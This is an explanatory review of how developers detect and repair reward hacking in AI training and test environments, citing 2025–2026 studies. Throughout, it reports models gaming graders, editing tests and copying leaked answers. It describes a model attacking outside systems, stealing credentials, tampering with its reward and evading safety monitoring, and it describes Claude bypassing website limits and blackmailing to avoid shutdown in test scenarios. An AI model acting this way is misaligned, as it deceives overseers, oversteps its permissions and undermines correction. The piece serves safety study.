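Some of the 305 fixes addressed ordinary faults, such as crashes, broken tasks and repeated submissions, rather than exploits. The counts for these ordinary faults add up to 216, compared with 118 for the faults in the table. An environment can appear under several faults, so the sums are only a rough guide. Sixty environments revealed answers, but agents may not have used the answers in all of them, so a leak isn't proof of an exploit.

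Ordinary faults can still distort training. If a crash makes the grader return a score of zero, training discourages whatever the model was doing at the time. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros tend to follow certain kinds of behaviour, so they bias what the model learns.

### Repairs that moved the exploit elsewhere

Agents in several coding environments had access to the project's full history, including the fix they were supposed to work out. The team rebuilt the repositories without any history later than the starting point. In one audit after that repair, agents in the OpenSWE environment downloaded the project or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so training would have strongly favoured downloading.

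The team wrote rules that allow or block particular sites, pages and types of request, because turning off the network entirely would have broken tasks that need to install software. The rules also have to cover public package libraries, because these can contain later versions of the code the agent is supposed to repair.

In another environment, agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C, and the sandbox contained the test programs. To catch agents that just stored the right outputs, the grader also used copies of the tests with different names and spacing. One agent built a table of stored outputs that ignored those differences. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The team then altered the programs more deeply without changing what they did, and the table missed 98.6% of them. The repair defeats the old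 table, but a later agent might build a better one. Zarov and colleagues regard new test programs for every build as the complete fix.

The scoring needed to change because programs could earn points by giving the same answer to every case. In a graphics environment, 93% of the visible cases in one group were supposed to fail, so a program that rejected every case earned most of that group's points. Rejecting everything accounted for about 80% of each of the three highest scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best program that did not exploit the scoring scored 0.37.

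Most of these repairs removed the credit that a guess would earn. For tasks that require telling valid inputs from invalid ones, the team used a measure called Youden's J:

J = (share of valid inputs accepted) + (share of invalid inputs rejected) − 1.

The score is the share of valid inputs a program accepts plus the share of invalid inputs it rejects, minus 1. A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program scores 1. A cryptography environment had instead multiplied the two shares, which also gives 0 for a constant answer but gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for tossing a coin. In a simulation of that environment, a coin-tossing program scored about 12,200 points, eight times as much as a partly complete reference program.

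One existing safeguard had never worked. It was supposed to isolate programs that agents had written from scratch from other software during grading, but it failed to start, and the grader ran the programs without it. The team discovered this when a server supposedly written in Rust launched another server written in Python. The team now checks the source code and the build process before running the program.

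Zarov and colleagues sum up these cases as "close the property, not the symptom". Blocking one source of an answer leaves other sources open, whereas generating new tests makes any stored answer useless. They also recommend submitting trivial programs, such as one with no output, and checking that each scores about zero. Repairs can also interfere with legitimate work, and in 23 environments the team had to fix safeguards that blocked legitimate programs, or limits and graders that hid results.

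The appendix describes what went wrong in more detail than OpenAI Five's log, but it groups the fixes by type and gives no dates. It reports the effects of some individual repairs but includes no training run without them. The model's average score on 16 separate benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps, but this doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

### Leftover answers and a lenient grader in Maco-RL

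Zhang and colleagues, at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found similar leaks while training models with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In some attempts, the models took the fix from the project's history. In others, they copied the missing code from build leftovers, from installed copies of the project or from a neighbouring folder.

In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts in CodeWorld, an environment for adding features to existing software. It happened in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, which is the share that matters more for training.

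The team removed the revealing histories and leftover copies. It also isolated the protected test files and restored the originals before grading, so a model could not raise its score by editing the tests. The paper gives no exploit rate after these changes and does not compare models trained with and without them. The team saw the same copying when it tested models on two public benchmarks, so the leaks could have inflated benchmark scores as well as training rewards.

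Zhang and colleagues documented another set of repairs more fully. In the office tasks, a command does nothing unless it follows a fixed format, but the model that graded the attempts did not penalise format errors enough. At step 93, one attempt received the full reward although the system had rejected 90 commands over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected commands, and the reward soon collapsed.

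The team tightened the grading so that only successful commands counted towards completing a task. It also returned to an earlier saved model three times, each time with a further change:

| Resumed from step | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1 points off for each format error | Training deteriorated again at step 146 |
| 130 | At most 50 turns instead of 150, and half as much text | The reward collapsed again at step 187 |
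| 170 | The first badly formatted command ends the attempt with no reward | Training stayed stable through step 270 |

The abandoned branches are useful comparisons because they show how the same saved model developed without the latest change, but each branch ran only once. The final repair held for 100 steps, which is encouraging but not much longer than the 76 steps the problem took to return after the first restart.

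### Other developers' repairs

By March 2025, OpenAI had patched the environments in a large training run to stop a model from exploiting them. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported that a frontier reasoning model had learned to make coding tasks count as passed without solving them. Both lead researchers had seen exploits in games, Baker in hide-and-seek and Huizinga in the work on Go-Explore.

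Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repairs before and during a much larger run. In early experiments, the models downloaded newer releases of the software they were supposed to fix, or looked up the published solution. Xiaomi removed later versions and leftover files, restricted the network, and told the models not to retrieve existing solutions. It also rewrote some of these failures so that the model recognised its mistake and continued properly, and added these examples to an earlier stage of training.

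Xiaomi then had a separate AI agent search the environments for leaks, and it found many that the clean-up had missed. The company repaired them and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. During training, regular audits guided further repairs. A grading model also examined many of the coding attempts as they came in and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that one relied on a leaked or outside answer.

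Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of logged attempts throughout the final runs. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the percentage refers to all of them, a step could still include up to about 500 confirmed exploits. The figure also excludes exploits that the grading model missed.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of the 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment, about a fifth, still contained the reference code in the project's history. Xiaomi may have trained its own model on a cleaner version, but if it used the same tasks, the agent that searched for leaks missed a large and fairly simple one.

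Xiaomi compared smaller training runs with and without the grading model. With it, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 and the attempts stayed at a manageable length. Without it, the attempts quickly grew longer and improvement was hard to sustain. Separate audits found that models trained without it increasingly used workarounds such as hiding errors or relaxing checks. However, the grading model also ranked honest solutions by quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving exploits no reward. Xiaomi reports no similar comparison for its repairs to the environments.

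### Training with and without the repairs

A full comparison would require training the model at least twice, and Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model alone. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, made the comparison at Tencent with a small, 4-billion-parameter model. They built 256 coding tasks with known weaknesses, such as test files that the model could edit. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits.

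When a program detected a likely exploit, a larger language model proposed a repair. The flagged attempt kept its reward, so training gave the model being trained no immediate incentive to hide what it was doing. The system applied the repair only if it left the task description and existing tests intact, stopped the exploit and still let correct solutions pass. It then copied successful repairs to similar tasks.

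The table gives the share of training attempts that passed the visible tests without solving the task. The last column shows how many of 120 new tasks the model solved honestly at least once in eight tries. Lu and colleagues did not repair the new tasks.

| Change to training | Exploits in training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.7% |
| No reward if a model judged the written reasoning and code to be an exploit | 39.55% | 24.2% |
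| No reward if a check of the code and its execution found an exploit | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks with a suspected exploit | 44.62% | 21.7% |
| Repairs before training, task by task | 37.19% | 20.8% |
| Repairs before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repairs during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairing the tasks clearly helped. The evidence that repairs must happen during training is weaker, because copying repairs widely before training prevented just as many exploits. The five-point difference in new tasks solved could easily be due to chance, especially since each version seems to have had only one training run. Task-by-task repairs before training failed because they fixed only nine of the 256 tasks.

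Removing suspicious tasks also worked badly, because false alarms and real exploits together eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55, leaving the model almost nothing to practise on. Withholding the reward after checking the code's execution stopped the exploits but also denied credit to some correct programs that ran slowly.

Lu and colleagues also tested a late repair, as developers might need to make if they found exploits halfway through a run. Their model initially used exploits in 88.3% of training attempts. The repairs reduced this to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still used exploits in 85.7% of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks. A low rate in repaired environments can therefore mean only that the exploit no longer works there. The result comes from one small model that had been trained on exploits beforehand, so other models may recover better.

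A count of repairs is also of little use unless someone tests the repairs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model assessed whether new tests would block known exploits and classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired. Running the exploits against the new tests showed that only one of the seven was repaired. Zarov and colleagues confirmed each fault before fixing it, but they do not report replaying every exploit after the 305 fixes.

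### Cutting off the live internet at Anthropic

Developers also repair the environments where they test models. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026) adds that the sites included government websites, and that Anthropic planned better monitoring and more frequent reports.

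Anthropic had already changed its tests that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations with automated monitors and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had exploited various configuration mistakes.

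That result covers only evaluations that Anthropic ran with its own sandbox tools. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that one incident happened in another organisation's test environment, where a configuration mistake gave the model internet access.

The summer's blocking program and the October suspension address different problems. The program looks for unexpected access, so it may not stop a model that is allowed to browse but submits a form it should have left alone. The suspension prevents this during evaluations by cutting the connection, which is clear without a comparison run. However, it does not cover internal use, where Claude had also taken such actions, and it does not change the model. While it lasts, Anthropic cannot use its internal evaluations to test whether Claude respects the restrictions on live websites.

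## How far the earlier repairs anticipate those made to language models

Someone who had read about box surfing and Q*bert in 2021 would recognise much of what General Reasoning and Xiaomi did in 2026. The later repairs clearly resemble the earlier ones and may also descend from them, through shared people and methods. It would take more evidence than a resemblance to show that a careful reader of the game cases could have predicted what would happen with language models.

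### The same cycle, with language models in it

Dharna and colleagues retell a case from between the two periods. In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse, first by imitating online videos of people playing and then with rewards for obtaining items such as a crafting table. The agent found that if it clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory. The agent had not crafted the item and could not use it, but still received the reward. Without a real crafting table, the agent never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe.

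The team also had a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games. Training that network did not produce phantom items, and the researchers suspected that it already crafted properly often enough to reach the larger rewards that came later. A better starting point therefore seems to have prevented the exploit without any change to the game or the reward. Agents that began with random play rarely had this option. Language models always start from earlier training, and Xiaomi used this by adding corrected examples to an earlier stage.

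Researchers still choose between changing the reward and changing the environment. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project, searched for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and a classifier scored how unsafe each response looked. The search drifted towards prompts so odd that they fooled the classifier, and its archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team changed the reward by replacing the score with a judge that compares responses. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, one program found the reference answer in memory and altered it. A new scoring formula would not help if programs could still overwrite the answer, so the obvious repair is to change the environment to prevent that.

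People also still have to read what the system did. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own experiments, sometimes hit a two-hour limit and edited its code to extend it to four hours. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time.

Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) do not fix the old failures and can "supercharge" them. Their collection shows convincingly that the failures persist. It is weaker evidence that they have become worse, because most of the anecdotes include no comparison with a less capable system on the same task, though a NetHack experiment does.

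### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack's Oracle task gives an agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward from a language model. They showed Llama 2 pairs of the short messages that NetHack prints, such as "The door opens.", and asked which it preferred. They then trained a separate network to predict these choices, with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human judges. Its predictions became the second reward. The agent was an ordinary game-playing network.

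An agent could build up such a reward by triggering the same message repeatedly, much as the bicycle collected points on every lap. The team guarded against this in advance by dividing the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. If that power is 1, an agent earns 1 point the first time it triggers a 1-point message, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third, for a total of about 5.2 points after 100 times instead of 100.

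The trained agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of episodes, where no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues, who cite the 2024 publication, give 40%.) The researchers found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold, then approached another monster without attacking it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and if the agent lived long enough, one of them looked like the Oracle. The success check relied on appearance, so it awarded the points.

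The fault was in the task's own reward, but agents trained on that reward alone had not found it, so an audit using those agents would have passed the task as sound. An audit can therefore show only that the agents used in it found no fault. Box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes, which suggests that an audit can also miss exploits if the search is too short. Xiaomi's stated reason for auditing throughout training is that a changing model may find shortcuts that the search before training missed.

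The extra reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, which the exploit happened to require, but it did not directly reward hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward produced sensible behaviour on its own but their sum did not.

The team also tested a version in which success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating. Their method succeeded less often in this version but still did well, so the language model's reward helped with the real task too. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping the meaning nearly the same, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording left the check for success as faulty as before, so it was not a repair, and a later agent could still have found the mold.

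This is decent evidence that foundation models make exploits worse, at least in the sense that they help an agent reach exploits that weaker methods miss, but it concerns only one exploit in one game.

### What was handed down

Motif directly reuses the 2017 formula, and training language models on human preferences is a much larger case of direct reuse. The method of Christiano and colleagues became a standard way to make language models behave as people want, though its earlier weakness remained.

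Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Dharna and colleagues recount that the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. At least once, it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano thought that a weak predictor of sentiment is much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scores best however the story starts. Agents in the 2017 experiments had likewise sought out whatever a reward model overestimated.

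Many of the same people also worked on both game-playing agents and language models. Baker and Huizinga, who led the 2025 study of a model that cheated at coding, had both worked on the Minecraft agent. Mikayel Samvelyan, who described the shield farming in StarCraft, also described the fooled classifier in Rainbow Teaming. Zarov and colleagues cite work that Jakob Foerster led in 2018 when they discuss how to divide credit among cooperating language models.

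Particular repairs are harder to trace. General Reasoning's freshly generated tests make stored answers useless, just as sticky actions made memorised Atari sequences useless. But two teams with the same problem could easily arrive at that solution independently, and shared authors do not show that the idea came from the earlier work. The method of learning a reward from choices plainly did descend from that work, but for most repairs to environments, rediscovery seems at least as likely as borrowing.

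### Exploits that affect other behaviour

A Q*bert agent that has learned to bait enemies can only move a joystick, so what it learned affects only how it plays the game. A language model uses a single network to fix software, advise people and browse websites, so learning to cheat in one kind of task might change how it behaves in others.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on artificially written documents about ways to cheat, and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. Models that discovered the exploits went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to the summary in Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those other situations.

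MacDiarmid also co-authored *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger experiment. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable, to approximate a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent exploits. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus and placed it in simulations of recent security incidents.

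In one simulation, researchers told the model it had access to the real internet and that no targets outside the test were in scope. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, moved through a computer cluster in search of the answer key and tried to take over the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The starting model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

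That makes the exploits a plausible cause, and Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. Long training towards any score might make a model more aggressive, even if it never found a way to cheat, so a stronger test would compare Hacker-Opus with a model trained for just as long in repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or no misaligned action that would score well. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or pursued reward beyond the current episode. Its written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment evaluations hardly reveal that anything is wrong with the model, so even this narrower misbehaviour is a problem for testing.

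Other experiments found less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the effect outside Anthropic's production environments and found misalignment at low rates. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some exploits and could sometimes find new ones in unfamiliar environments. The model did not become more broadly misaligned, and apart from seeking success where that was fairly easy, its habits carried over very little.

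These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Hacker-Opus and the model in the smaller experiment both mainly pursued reward. They differed in how far they would go to get it, which could reflect the size of the model, the amount of training or the kinds of exploit available. The evidence supports the claim that exploits learned in training can generalise to seriously harmful behaviour, but it does not yet show how often this happens in ordinary training runs.

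Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found a milder case of reward gaming spreading to other behavior. A model they trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, although it was not directly rewarded for this.

None of the game teams reported that learning an exploit led an agent to misbehave in unrelated situations. They could hardly have looked for this, since a Q*bert agent acts only in Q*bert. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that game agents were free of the problem, but it is a good reason to treat the problem as new in practice. After a repair to CoastRunners, the boat would at worst have kept circling. A team that repairs a coding environment halfway through training may also have to deal with what the model has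 already learned from cheating there.

### Changing the task description

Inoculation prompting has no counterpart in the game cases, because it works by changing how the task is described to the model. During training, developers tell the model that the exploit is acceptable. The model may still learn to exploit the task, but developers hope it will learn to do so as something permitted, and won't come to treat cheating against people's wishes as normal. A game agent that receives only pixels has no such description to change. Rewording the instructions to Llama 2 for the NetHack agent is only loosely similar, since that changed the agent's reward.

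Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting but agreed with a reader that they could conclude little about it, because misalignment was rare to begin with and the error bars were wide. Qi and colleagues recommend attacking the environments before training, monitoring during training, and using inoculation prompting as a second line of defence against exploits that slip through. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that inoculation prompting and training in good character have not solved the problem in practice, mainly because tasks that are hard to check are graded poorly. It leaves open whether perfect grading would be enough, since the structure of some environments may reward the appearance of success.

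If Redwood Research is right about the cause, the earlier repairs matter even more now, because better grading is a repair to the reward. But research summaries and business plans have no equivalent of the Doom engine or a finish line to grade them against.

### A repair that fits the test too closely

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. The paper traces this behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, so it is not an exploit in the same sense as the game cases. The attempts are still relevant to any repair that starts from a known failure.

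The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Averaged over three such tests, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant declined the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of that data, it fell to about 1%.

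They then tried something much less like the test. In the new transcripts, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Rate on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also explains why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
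| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and did better on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had lowered the score on those tests without reducing misalignment on the held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving much of it in place.

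Game researchers faced a version of this problem. The blind StarCraft agents won familiar battles and failed in new ones, and Ha and Schmidhuber could choose a sensible temperature only because they had the real Doom as a separate test. The problem is harder to detect in language models. A memorised StarCraft routine fails visibly as soon as the starting positions change, but when a model behaves well in every familiar dilemma, developers have no obvious sign of where it will behave badly.

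Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning exploits in environments that encourage them. They write that preventing this still requires rewards consistent with the behaviour developers want.

### Who makes the repairs now

In the game cases, people noticed the exploits and wrote the repairs. Models now do much of this work. At Xiaomi, a grading model cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits before the system compared the attempts at each task.

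Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. One cheats and earns 1, three succeed honestly and earn 1, and four fail and earn 0. If an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other seven, the cheat and the honest successes each have an advantage of 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, so training reinforces them equally. If the grader sets the cheat's reward to zero, the cheat's advantage falls to 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43, and each honest success's rises to 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. Training then discourages the exploit and reinforces the honest solutions more strongly. If the other seven attempts had all failed, the correction would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

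This works only if the grader recognises the exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an experiment in which a language model judged whether software patches were malicious and was right 55.4% of the time, little better than chance if malicious and harmless patches were equally common. The paper instead confirms exploits by running them where possible, because whether a program passes the tests doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It also describes TestJack, a system that writes extra tests for solutions that have already passed and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 34.4% of 4,487 attempts that had passed the original tests, though some of those were presumably honest mistakes rather than exploits.

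Beigi and colleagues use two models to automate the contest between finding exploits and detecting them. The Hacker searches for responses that a fixed reward model overrates, and the Auditor learns to recognise those responses from the reward model's internal activity. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits in others. The arrangement resembles that of the hiders and seekers, but the researchers trained the Auditor to target exploits specifically, whereas the hiders and seekers learned to counter whatever helped the other side.

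Models also write some of the repairs. In the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues used, Claude drafted the scenarios and answers, and rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. People designed the procedure, formed the hypotheses about what had gone wrong and chose the audits that would count as evidence.

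That division of labour is probably typical, though the companies say little about it. Dharna and colleagues argue that manual inspection cannot keep up with the number of exploits that capable models may find, and favour automated defences that keep adapting. They also ask who will check those defences, since a defence trained towards a score can exploit that score too. The fooled classifier in Rainbow Teaming shows that this problem occurs in practice. Human checking is most valuable where a mistake would affect every later judgement, such as in deciding whether the grader is right.

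### What a reader in 2021 could have predicted

A reader of the game cases could have predicted that agents blocked from one exploit would often find another. When General Reasoning's agents lost access to a project's history, for example, they downloaded the fix instead. The reader could also have expected longer training to turn up more exploits, and would have known to distrust a rising score.

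Dharna and colleagues are very likely right that retraining cannot reliably prevent the next exploit, but the anecdotes they cite are oddly chosen. The wedding-party story includes no repair. In another, Claude 3 Opus remarked that a sentence about pizza toppings looked like part of a test, which is not an exploit. The digital organisms that got past a randomised test and the agents that switched from using the project's history to using the internet are much better evidence.

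The game cases were far less useful for predicting that cheating at coding might lead a model to attack other people's computers. The nearest precedent is an agent that finds a new exploit in the same environment, which is very different from stealing credentials. There was also nothing in the game cases to suggest that writing permission to cheat into a task might limit the damage.

The earlier cases partly anticipate a smaller finding by Zarov and colleagues. Their organisations of agents refused harmful actions almost without exception throughout training, but in two of three test scenarios the agents became persistently less likely to report a problem to the people overseeing them. The researchers suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. The boat in CoastRunners had likewise ignored the finish line, which brought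 no reward. Someone who remembered the boat might have expected unrewarded behaviour to fade, but would still have had to think of measuring how often agents reported problems.
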